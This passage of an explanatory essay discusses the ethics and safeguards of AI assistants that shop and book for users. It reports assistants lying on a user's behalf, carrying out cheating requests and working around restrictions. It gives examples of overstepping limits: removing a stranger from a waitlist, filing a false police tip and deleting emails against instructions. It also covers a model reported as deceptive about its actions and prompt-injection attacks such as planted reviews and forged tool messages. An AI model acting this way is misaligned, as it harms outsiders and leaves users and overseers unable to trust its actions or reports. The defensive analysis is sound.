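More deals may also become worthwhile. Anthropic's employees traded things that might otherwise have gone unused, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. At almost no cost, a small hotel's assistant could answer detailed questions that its website doesn't cover, such as those about quiet rooms or late arrivals.

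Shahidi and colleagues also warn of congestion and of prices that are harder to understand, and they consider the overall effect on welfare an open question. Congestion could arise because hotels have to do some work to answer inquiries that assistants can send with almost no effort. If each of 1,000 travellers' assistants asks 50 hotels for a quote, the hotels must answer 50,000 requests for at most 1,000 bookings. A small fee per request, refunded when the guest books, would discourage pointless inquiries but also make comparing prices more expensive. Hotels could make prices harder to understand by quoting a low room rate and adding fees later. Requiring them to give assistants the full price at the start would keep prices easy to compare.

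## Moral responsibility for what an assistant does

An assistant that bargains with a hotel for Ana can also lie for her. It might claim that another hotel has offered her a room for $230 when no such offer exists. It might cancel her dinner reservation by saying that a guest has fallen ill, when she has found a restaurant she likes better. It might also demand a refund from a small guesthouse over a broken kettle, quoting every clause of the booking terms in a tone that Ana would be ashamed to use in person.

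Courts have sometimes treated a lie about a rival offer as fraud. But if cancelling is free, the invented illness probably breaks no law, and Ana may be entitled to her refund. The message still misled the restaurant's staff, and it is not obvious who owes them an apology.

### Lies that nobody requested

Ana may never have asked for the lie. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested whether assistants mislead people without being told to. In a simulated company, employees had their assistants divide up some work. Two of the employees had told colleagues in confidence that they wanted to avoid a man who had harassed them, but one of the two had to work with him. Their assistants learned this from private messages they had been told not to reveal, and another assistant kept asking them for reasons. Each could give a false reason for declining, reveal the secret, refuse to explain,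 or accept the task its user wanted to avoid.

Of 140 assistants running on open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid the man. Of these, 41 made false claims, such as that their user was well prepared for the other task, and 66 used a true fact to hide the real reason. The other 28 misled nobody, mostly by declining to explain, so an honest option existed. In 20 of the 41 cases of false claims, the model had written in its reasoning that the claim was false, and in 18 of those it went on to explain the problem away. Telling the assistants never to lie on their user's behalf made almost no difference. Thirty of 100 made false claims with that instruction, compared with 28 without it.

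One variation of the experiment resembled the false excuse for cancelling dinner. One of the employees was avoiding a man who was free only at four o'clock, and a colleague asked her for a meeting at that time. In 8 of 10 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's assistant described this meeting as a fixed commitment that prevented her from working with him. Assistants usually offered to move the meeting when she had no reason to avoid him. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely used the excuse. Across all nine models in the main experiment, 31 of 180 assistants offered a favour, such as help with a review, that the employee had never agreed to.

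These rates come from one scenario, which Taraz and colleagues designed so that an assistant could not be honest, discreet and successful at once. Many people would also forgive a lie that protected someone from a harasser. The experiment is better evidence that a harmless request can lead to a lie than it is evidence of how often assistants lie to restaurants.

### When people delegate a task that rewards cheating

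Other lies begin with the user. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people to report ten rolls of a die, at one cent for a one and up to six cents for a six. Anyone could earn more by reporting higher numbers. Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest delegated the reporting to a simple program, and the researchers varied how they instructed it:

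| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, with 801 people, a control group again reported the rolls themselves, but everyone else could choose whether to delegate. About half of those with the choice delegated, regardless of how they had to give instructions, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

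The researchers think a vague goal lets people profit from a lie without having to state it. *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, compares this to sending a drone into a shop to fetch an item instead of shoplifting in person. The dial makes the difference look somewhat larger than it is, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, but the main results also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers. Participants could earn at most 60 cents.

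A third study is closer to Ana's situation because she gives her assistant instructions in ordinary language. In it, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and an AI model. By the participants' own description, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, a share similar to that with explicit rules. There was no evidence that people asked the model to cheat more than they asked the human. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%, but about half of the human agents refused such requests, although refusing could cost them money.

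A fourth study replaced the die roll with a tax declaration. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross. This time, they asked for slightly more cheating from models than from human agents, telling models to declare 82.9% of the income on average and human agents 85.0%. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, and models carried out 60% to 95%.

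The researchers tried three safeguards: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting this particular task is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting it. They placed each one either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The ban at the end of the request worked best in both tasks. In the die task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating with any of the safeguards, but the other three models still cheated in most cases unless the ban came at the end of the request. A provider relying on such bans would have to foresee every form of dishonesty and prohibit each one.

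All four models are now old. The instruction "never lie" failed in Taraz and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that general instructions remain weak with newer models, although nobody in that experiment had asked for a lie.

Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people cooperated more when they delegated to software in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It also cites an older experiment in which people tended to pick human agents who would give the least to others. The temptation to let someone else do the unpleasant part therefore predates AI, although a human agent may refuse.

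### The responsibility gap

In August 2026, Australian media reported on a man they called Andrew, who had asked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run themselves, to book his gym classes. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) says the assistant soon told him of a way to book further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the assistant could move him to the top. It replied that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The assistant had tested this by removing the person in first place. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), notes that the assistant could not undo the removal.

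Cases like this raise a problem that the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally deserve blame for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. Andrew did not tell the assistant to remove anybody, and its developers had probably never heard of his gym. The software performed the act, but it presumably feels no guilt, and punishing it would achieve nothing. According to this argument, nobody is to blame for the stranger losing a place in the queue.

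The argument is too strict about how much a person must foresee to be blamed. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose near a playground is to blame for a bite even without having foreseen which child it would hurt. ASD had already warned that AI agents may find loopholes that achieve a goal in ways their users did not intend. A developer who gives such software access to websites, and does nothing to stop it changing other people's bookings, can foresee this kind of harm. A company that sells an assistant and runs it on its own computers has even less excuse, because it can test the software, watch for failures and correct them. Developers of open-source software lose much of that control once somebody else runs it, so the user bears more of the responsibility.

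A user's responsibility depends on what they knew. When Andrew asked about the waiting list, his assistant had just told him that it could get around the gym's limits, so he had reason to ask how it would move him up. At worst he was careless, since he had only asked whether it was possible. A participant who turned the dial to "maximize profit" has a much weaker defence, because the die had already been rolled and the program could raise the profit only by lying about the result. A vague instruction does not excuse a user who kept it vague to avoid knowing how it would be carried out.

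If Ana asks a commercial assistant to cancel dinner, she is less to blame than either of them, because she has no reason to expect the assistant to make up a story about a sick guest. But if she reads the story afterwards and repeats it when the restaurant asks how her friend is, she is lying too.

Responsibility can also be shared. The company behind the gym's booking system was careless not to check who was cancelling, whether or not anybody used an assistant. Sharing responsibility might lead everyone to point to someone else until nobody feels responsible. But each party can be fully to blame for its own failure, so the booking company's mistake does not excuse the developer's.

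The opposite danger is that the blame falls on whoever is easiest to identify. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for an operator who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation and its maker. A user who clicks "approve" on a prompt that leaves out the important facts could easily be blamed in the same way.

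Even so, a small gap in responsibility remains, because sometimes the provider will have tested carefully, the user will have given a sensible instruction, and the assistant will still do something wrong that nobody could reasonably have expected. Such a case is best treated as an accident. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, and argued that we would think badly of the driver if he felt no more than a bystander does. Similarly, Andrew could owe the stranger an apology and an effort to get the place back, even if he had done nothing blameworthy.

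### Whose morality should the assistant follow?

In the gym case the assistant did something its user had not asked for, which Riedl and Desai call the "errant tool" problem. They use "bad tool" for software that helps a malicious user do harm. Many everyday requests fit neither category. Suppose Ana wants to leave Marta out of the weekend. She tells her assistant to book a table for three and, if Marta's assistant asks, to say that the trip is off. This is probably lawful, but it is unkind, and the message to Marta is a lie.

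Having the assistant obey Ana is the simplest answer, but it removes a check that human helpers provide. The case for obeying is that Ana is an adult who chooses her own friends, and Marta may have treated her badly in ways the assistant cannot see. However, a secretary might refuse to tell the lie, as many of the human agents in Köbis and colleagues' study refused to cheat, whereas an assistant's refusals depend on how its provider has built it.

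Alternatively, the provider could set limits that users cannot switch off. Ao and Wu (2026) point out in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* that OpenAI and Anthropic already combine some rules that nobody can override with behaviour that customers can adjust, while xAI puts more emphasis on user control. Such limits work even on users who do not want them. The objection is that a few companies would be writing moral rules for a large part of the population, who never voted on them. A company might also be tempted to call a rule ethical when the rule mainly protects its own business.

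Competition could weaken these limits. Ao and Wu model people who make deals through either an assistant that always cooperates or one that can also cheat. For illustration, suppose each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and the other side gets nothing. Selfish people always prefer to cheat. Others value mutual cooperation for its own sake, say as an extra 3. If the chance that the other side cooperates is q, cooperating is worth 6q to them and cheating is worth 5q + (1 − q), so they cooperate only if q is at least one half. If fewer than half of the population value cooperation this way and nobody has an assistant, everyone cheats.

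An assistant that visibly cannot cheat helps cooperative people trust each other. But selfish people can also see the restriction, and they take 5 from its users. Ao and Wu assume that traits that earn more money spread through the population, so cooperative people become rarer until nobody wants the honest assistant.

This conclusion is too gloomy for shopping. Buyers and sellers can usually walk away from a deal, and when Ao and Wu allow for this, one possible outcome is that everyone uses the honest assistant and refuses to deal with dishonest ones. People's characters also change for reasons other than money, and much more slowly than software does. The commercial pressure may still be real, since people preferred dishonest agents when Köbis and colleagues let them choose an agent by its record.

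Public rules would relieve that pressure by binding every provider equally, and elected lawmakers have a better claim to set them. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025), Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues suggest as a starting point that an assistant should do nothing that would be illegal for its user. They accept that the law is sometimes silent or ambiguous, and want assistants to respect users' well-being and society's norms as well as users' intentions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 report by Gabriel and many other researchers, describes the task as balancing the interests of four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant can go wrong by favouring any of them too much, including its user.

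Obeying the law is a good minimum, but the law permits too much to be the only standard. A diner can legally reserve three tables, but this does real damage when software does it for everybody. Leaving a friend out of a trip is also legal, and most people would not want a law against it.

The most defensible arrangement uses all three approaches. The law sets the minimum, the provider adds a short, published list of limits on how the assistant itself treats other people, starting with a ban on deceiving them, and the user decides everything else. Ana's assistant would then book the table for three without lecturing her, but would not tell Marta's assistant that the trip was off. It could reply that it does not discuss Ana's plans. That might make Marta suspicious, but Ana would face the same risk in answering honestly if Marta asked her directly.

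### People who never agreed to take part

Marta can at least complain to Ana, but the person removed from the gym's waiting list had no relationship with Andrew and might easily have blamed bad luck for the lost place. Such harms can be small individually and still add up. If an assistant harms a stranger once in 10,000 tasks, and ten million people each give it ten tasks a week, it harms 10,000 strangers a week, few of whom would know whom to contact.

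Sometimes no user is involved. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes things its Claude models had done on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one incident. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages, and it submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

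The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic considered the overall impact of the incidents minimal. The police objected that these "cases involve real victims, grieving families". CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after the event. The police called the delay unacceptable.

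There is hardly a responsibility gap here, because Anthropic chose the exercise and gave the model access to live pages, where a false statement on a form was an obvious risk. It later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Because the incidents arose in evaluations and internal use, they are poor evidence of how often an ordinary user's assistant would behave this way. The gym case is a single example, but it came from an ordinary errand.

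ASD advises people to use such software only for low-risk tasks and to review its actions, particularly when they may affect other people or outside services. Reviewing the actions helps protect other people if the user cares about them. A user who wants a place in a class may not ask how it became available, so the provider has to protect outsiders as well. It could bar its assistant from changing anyone else's booking, even when a website fails to prevent it, and give outsiders a way to report harm.

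### What delegation does to the user

Delegation also affects the user. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people exercise their judgment, and even their moral preferences, only by making choices. An assistant that chooses Ana's hotels, writes her apologies and haggles for her saves her hours but leaves her with less practice at all three.

There is little direct evidence on whether such practice matters for shopping and booking, but research on other activities gives some reason for concern. A 2020 study by Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot found that drivers who had used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. *To cheat or not to cheat?*, a study of undergraduates, found that students who felt more in control of their use of AI tended to depend on it more, and that this feeling did not protect them against academic dishonesty.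 Students who critically evaluated what the AI produced depended on it less (a standardised coefficient of −0.285, where 0 means no association) and were slightly less dishonest overall (−0.142). The student results are correlations, and they may not apply to booking a room, which, unlike writing an essay, is not supposed to teach anything.

Gabriel and colleagues argue that assistants should support a user's long-term flourishing and avoid encouraging excessive dependence. That doesn't require Ana to compare forty hotel rooms herself, and she may put the hours she saves to better use. But people often want to keep a task even when they can delegate it. After both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of the participants in Köbis and colleagues' third and fourth studies said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

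Awkward conversations are probably the task most worth doing oneself. If Ana wants to cancel a dinner or tell Marta that she isn't invited, the assistant can find the phone number and let Ana make the call. The die experiments also support this, since 95% of people were honest when they had to report the roll themselves.

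## Limits that designers can build in

Computer scientists were trying to define harm precisely enough for software to avoid it long before AI assistants could book and buy for their users. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots had to put protecting humans ahead of obeying them. One of the paper's examples is a software agent that is told to bring disk usage below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up.

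They proposed two constraints. Let C be a condition, such as "every file either still exists or has a copy on tape".

- dont-disturb(C): wherever C is true at the start, it must stay true after every step.
- restore(C): wherever C is true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the user's goal requires otherwise.

An agent must obey a dont-disturb constraint even if the user orders otherwise, but the user's orders can override a restore constraint. Under a dont-disturb constraint on deleting files, an agent that can free space only by deleting them must copy them to tape first or refuse. Under a restore constraint, an agent that decompresses a file to search it only has to compress it again afterwards. For Ana, "existing appointments stay in the calendar" could be a dont-disturb constraint, and "no spare tables on hold" could be a restore constraint. Her assistant could then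 hold two tables while comparing restaurants, as long as it released one before finishing.

Checking a plan against such constraints is fast because the software only compares each new action's effects with each constraint. However, Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows everything relevant, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects. They asked how to weaken these assumptions, none of which is true of a hotel website.

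The constraints also protect only what somebody thought to write down. Few people setting up an assistant to book gym classes would add "do not remove strangers from the waiting list". A blanket rule against changing anything the user did not mention would block too much, since every booking takes a room that another guest might have wanted. Designers can avoid much of this problem by listing what the assistant may do and blocking everything else. The list can be short, but this approach will also block useful actions that nobody anticipated.

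### Instructions and enforced limits

Designers can write a limit as an instruction to the model, such as "Ask before deleting email," or enforce it in separate software, for example with an email connection that has no delete command. An enforced limit works whatever the model outputs.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, the open-source assistant from the gym case, to sort email. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on Yue's real inbox the assistant started deleting emails. Yue's post of 23 February, reproduced in International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, says "I couldn't stop it from my phone" and describes running to the computer to end it. TechBriefly reports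 more than 200 deleted emails, whereas the AI Incident Database entry *Summer Yue* says only that the assistant attempted to delete them. The post describes deletion under way but gives no number.

According to Yue, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces a long conversation with a summary so that it fits in the model's input. The summary left out the instruction to wait. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the problem with an open-weight model. They asked it to suggest deletions but not to act without permission, and it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction and a neutral prompt such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of the 100. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction.

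Across a wider set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Losses may be smaller in practice. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 user constraints from real coding sessions and found that summaries dropped 19% of them overall, but 36% of those about how to work, a category that includes "wait for my approval."

Wang and colleagues raised retention of the user's instructions above 90% by storing them separately and adding them to each summary. Assistants should do this, but it is not enough. When the researchers had the user repeat the instruction after compaction, the model still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Yue wanted only suggestions, so an assistant with read-only access could have done the job without deleting anything.

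Enforced limits are reliable only for what they control. In Liu's tests on two models, a checklist in the prompt raised the share of successful bookings by 9 and 5 percentage points. A filter outside the model, which removed advertising labels, reviews and optional form fields before the model saw the page, raised it by 5 and 4 points. For one model, the filter cut the share of bookings that disclosed an unneeded detail from 8.8% to 0.3%. But it could not make the model ask for consent when the user's instructions required it. An assistant therefore needs several limits, each covering something the others miss.

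### Access, money and time

The most basic limit is on which accounts the assistant can reach and what it can do in them. To plan the weekend, Ana's assistant needs to read her calendar and one email thread, but it doesn't need to delete anything or open her bank account. This limit prevents whole categories of harm, but it doesn't prevent mistakes within the permitted accounts, such as booking the wrong weekend. An assistant that can read all of Ana's email may also be able to get into accounts she never connected, because many websites reset forgotten passwords by email. Giving the assistant its own email address and forwarding only relevant messages would prevent this.

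A spending cap limits the size of a loss if it applies to the right total. Ana's assistant booked four rooms instead of one, at $578 each. A $600 cap on the whole trip would have stopped the $2,312 charge, but a $600 cap on each purchase would have let the assistant book the same four rooms separately. Neither cap would stop a free restaurant reservation or an overpriced room that is within budget.

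Ana could also restrict payments to approved sellers, which would have blocked the fake hotel. This works less well for a large booking site, because approving the site may mean approving every hotel on it. Restricting payments also favours big chains over small guesthouses that Ana hasn't heard of but might prefer.

A delay gives somebody time to notice a mistake. The assistant drafts the booking, and the software waits an hour or until Ana responds before submitting it. During that hour, a separate program can compare the dates in the draft with those in Ana's message. But the delay helps little if nobody checks the draft, and the room may sell out during the wait. Sometimes the delay can come after the purchase. Airlines selling flights to or from the United States must either hold a fare for 24 hours or allow free cancellation for that long, if the customer books at least a week before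 departure. An assistant can then secure the seat immediately and give Ana a day to object.

Refundable options extend this to purchases without such a rule. If two nights cost $578 non-refundable and $618 refundable, the refundable room is cheaper on average when the chance that Ana will need to cancel is above 40/618, or about 6.5%. With three friends who might drop out, the chance is probably higher than that. Weld and Etzioni thought software could usually restore what it had changed because most of its actions are reversible, and paying for a refundable rate makes a booking reversible too. The protection ends at the cancellation deadline, so the assistant should put that date in Ana's calendar. Preferring refundable options also makes it easier for the assistant to hold three tables at once, so there should be a limit on how many reservations it can hold.

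### Records and stop controls

These limits don't show Ana what the assistant did, and the assistant's own report may be false. OpenAI withheld its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly for this reason. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's safety chief, the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting its actions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report and adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

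OpenAI had reported an improvement in the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which was significantly less likely to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions. A new model can therefore be less honest than the one before it, even when it is more capable. OpenAI caught the problem before release, but a user whose provider changes the model overnight cannot repeat the company's tests.

Ana needs records of the assistant's actions that come from a source other than the model. The hotel can send its confirmation directly to her, her bank can notify her of each charge, and the program that runs the assistant's commands can log each one as it happens. If the assistant falsely claimed to have cancelled a subscription, Ana could notice that no confirmation had arrived from the seller. These records do not prevent mistakes, and they help only if someone checks them. Software could do much of the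 checking by comparing the assistant's report with the receipts and alerting Ana when they differ.

It also matters who holds the log. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that logs could help companies show that a user authorised a purchase. A provider in a dispute with Ana would therefore control the main evidence. Jenkins and colleagues warn that the relevant log may belong to another company, and suggest cryptographic checks that reveal whether anyone has altered a record. Ana should also be able to download her own copy.

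A stop control has to work outside the model as well. Yue's messages telling the assistant to stop went to the same software that was already failing to follow an instruction. A better control cuts off the assistant's access to email, browser and payment method, and works from any device. Even that may come too late, because an assistant that deletes two messages a second will have removed 120 if its user takes a minute to find the button. A limit on deletions per hour would give the user more time to stop it.

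Stopping an assistant partway through a task can cause problems. If Ana's assistant has paid for the train but not the hotel, cutting its access leaves her with train tickets but no room. The stop control should therefore block new commitments immediately and list the existing ones for her, with the deadline for cancelling each.

### Mandates and Google's payment protocol

The hotel and Ana's bank cannot see a spending cap set by the provider. Mandates solve this by putting Ana's limits in a signed digital record that other companies can check. Google announced one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025 with more than 60 partners.

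The protocol relies on digital signatures. Ana's phone holds a secret key and uses it to calculate a code from the text of the mandate. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that this key produced the code and that nobody has changed the text since. In the version that Google published in 2025, a purchase with Ana present works like this:

1. Ana asks for a room, and her assistant finds one.
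2. The hotel's software produces a cart with the room, dates, terms and total price, and signs it. This commits the hotel to the offer.
3. Ana's phone displays the cart. She approves it with her face or fingerprint, and the phone signs it. The result is a cart mandate.
4. The hotel checks that Ana's signature is valid and that the cart has not changed.
5. The card network and Ana's bank receive a separate payment mandate, which includes a note that an assistant took part and whether Ana was present.

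If Ana will be absent when the assistant buys, she signs an intent mandate in advance. The mandate has fixed fields for some of her conditions, such as which sellers she permits, whether the purchase must be refundable and when the mandate expires. It also includes a plain-language description of her request, which the assistant writes and Ana confirms. When the assistant finds a suitable room, it sends the mandate to the hotel with the order. If the hotel doubts that its room fits her request, it can require Ana to come back and confirm.

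Ana's original request for "a hotel room under $300" is too vague for this. If the assistant writes "total at most $300", a two-night stay at $289 a night won't qualify. If it writes "at most $300 a night", the $289 room qualifies, but with a 14% tax the two nights cost $658.92, which could be much more than she expects. A clearer mandate would specify one refundable room from 12 to 14 June for at most $600 in total, including taxes and fees. That excludes the $289 room but allows a $260 room, which comes to $592.80 with tax. The greatest benefit of writing the mandate may be that it forces somebody to answer the questions Ana left open.

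Someone still has to check the order against the mandate. Software can check a date or a total exactly, but a condition such as "quiet and central" requires interpretation, and a hotel with an empty room has a reason to interpret it generously. The bank or payment service should therefore check the numerical limits itself. It also has to record when a mandate has been used. Otherwise, if the assistant sends the same $600 mandate to two hotels, each will find a valid signature, and Ana could pay for two rooms.

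A valid signature proves that Ana's key signed these exact terms, but not that she read them or that the assistant understood her. If she asked for the weekend of the 19th and the assistant wrote the 12th, the mandate will still be valid, but for the wrong weekend. The signature also doesn't show whether the assistant passed over a cheaper room because the provider earned a commission on this one. In a dispute over who bears the loss, the mandate would help Ana's case if the assistant departed from it, but hurt her case if she had signed the mistake. The provider should keep her original message with the mandate so that an investigator can compare them.

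### Identifying the assistant

The hotel may also want to know which assistant it is dealing with, and Visa and Mastercard have each built a scheme for this. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, released in October 2025, identifies an assistant when it arrives at a shop's website. The assistant signs its requests, and the shop looks up the matching public key to check that Visa has approved the assistant. Each signature applies to a particular site and expires quickly, so a thief who copies one can do little with it. The assistant can also pass on information that helps the shop recognise an existing customer.

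Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, concentrates on the payment. Mastercard registers the assistant and issues a payment token that only that assistant can use, within limits the user has agreed to. The bank can see that an assistant made the payment. Mastercard has since also added signed web requests, so the two schemes are now more similar.

Both schemes help a shop distinguish Ana's assistant from a thief's program, but they do not show whether Ana wanted the purchase. An approved assistant can buy the wrong thing, so a shop would also want to see a mandate. The schemes also cannot detect an assistant that sends no signature and imitates a human visitor. A shop could use the signatures to block every assistant that identifies itself. Approval by a card network also gives that network some control over which assistants can shop, and people who run open-source software on their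 own computers may find it hard to get approved.

### Separating instructions from content

Prompt injection can defeat an assistant that has passed every identity check. A language model receives Ana's request and the hotel's web page as one text, with no reliable marker for which instructions to follow. A review on that page might instruct AI assistants to send the guest's recent emails to a "verification" address. Training helps models ignore such text, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to it than GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying new wording, and needs only one version to work.

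*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that does not depend on the model noticing the attack. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take. A second model reads web pages and emails and extracts facts from them, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against security rules.

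If Ana asks her assistant to book the cheapest suitable hotel and email the hotel's address to her friends, the first model writes those steps before the assistant opens any hotel's page. The malicious review reaches only the second model. It may corrupt the hotel's name or price, but it cannot add a step that sends Ana's emails elsewhere. If the review tries to change the recipient of the planned email, the software can detect that the new email address came from a web page and block the message.

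On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, an assistant protected by CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without it. The protected assistant also used almost three times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive. The seven-point drop in completed tasks seems acceptable for an assistant that can read email and spend money.

Planning in advance reduces performance much more for assistants that use a browser, because they normally decide where to click after seeing the page. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2026) had a model write a complete plan, with alternatives for different situations, before it saw the screen. On a test of ordinary computer tasks, this kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models. A page could also still display misleading buttons or text to make the assistant follow the wrong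 alternative in a legitimate plan, which the researchers call branch steering. A hotel could use this to make the assistant conclude that the refundable rate has sold out.

Providers can therefore protect an assistant more cheaply when it gets data in a fixed format through direct connections to hotels and restaurants than when it has to browse. Even then, the separation does not protect against false data. If a hotel lies about its cancellation terms, the second model will rely on the false terms just as Ana would.

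### Assistants that refuse to break the law

The limits so far mostly protect Ana. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose one that also protects other people from her. They argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when the user orders them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", which would commit crimes for their users without the fear of prison that restrains a human accomplice. They also suggest that the law could place duties on AI agents directly without giving them the rights of a person.

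Their main concern is with agents that do the work of governments, where a refusal could prevent an abuse of power, but the argument is also reasonable for shopping. If Ana's assistant refuses to defeat a ticket site's security test, it prevents harm to the concertgoers who would have lost their seats. Punishing Ana afterwards does little for them, and the purchase may never be traced to her.

An assistant often cannot tell what the law requires. Buying a medicine may be legal with a prescription and a crime without one, and the rules may change across a border. Courts also disagree. In March 2026 a judge thought that Perplexity's assistant was probably breaking the law by entering Amazon accounts, and in August an appeals court disagreed. Between those rulings, an assistant that refused everything arguably illegal would have had to avoid Amazon, to its user's disadvantage. It would make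 more sense for assistants to refuse clear and serious violations and explain doubtful cases to the user. A breach of contract should usually be the user's decision, since the law generally lets people break a contract if they compensate the other side.

Even a clear rule helps only if the assistant follows it under pressure. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 750 simulated tasks in food delivery, local services and travel booking. Its list has 15 rules, two of which appear twice. Only one explicitly concerns illegal goods. Others forbid paying from someone else's account, paying without the user's final confirmation, and ordering food that contains a known allergen.

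The models each broke the rule being tested in 25% to 60% of tasks. Every task included a deliberate attempt to make the assistant break a rule, so these figures do not describe ordinary use. In some attacks, the attacker also controlled the assistant's memory, its tools or its standing instructions. In the delivery tasks, malicious requests from the user succeeded 20.3% of the time on average, and malicious text the assistant read while doing the task, such as a shop's description, succeeded 11.1% of the time. The second figure is the closest to what an honest user like Ana would face.

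Adding the relevant rules to the prompt reduced those two rates to 4.6% and 4.4%. It helped much less against attacks that altered a tool's results or the assistant's standing instructions, which still succeeded 45.3% and 43.4% of the time. Letting the models reason at length before acting made them more vulnerable to altered standing instructions in every comparison, by up to 42 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues think the models used the extra reasoning to justify obeying.

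In one case, a forged message from the ordering tool led even Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively cautious model, to place an order without the user's confirmation. A payment system that requires a fingerprint would have stopped the payment. The rule about allergens is harder to enforce through a payment system. In another task, false product information led an assistant to order food containing an allergen it knew the user had to avoid. Such an order could pass checks on the seller, the price and the fingerprint. A separate program could compare the ingredients with the user's allergies before checkout, but it would need an ingredient list from a source that the seller cannot alter.
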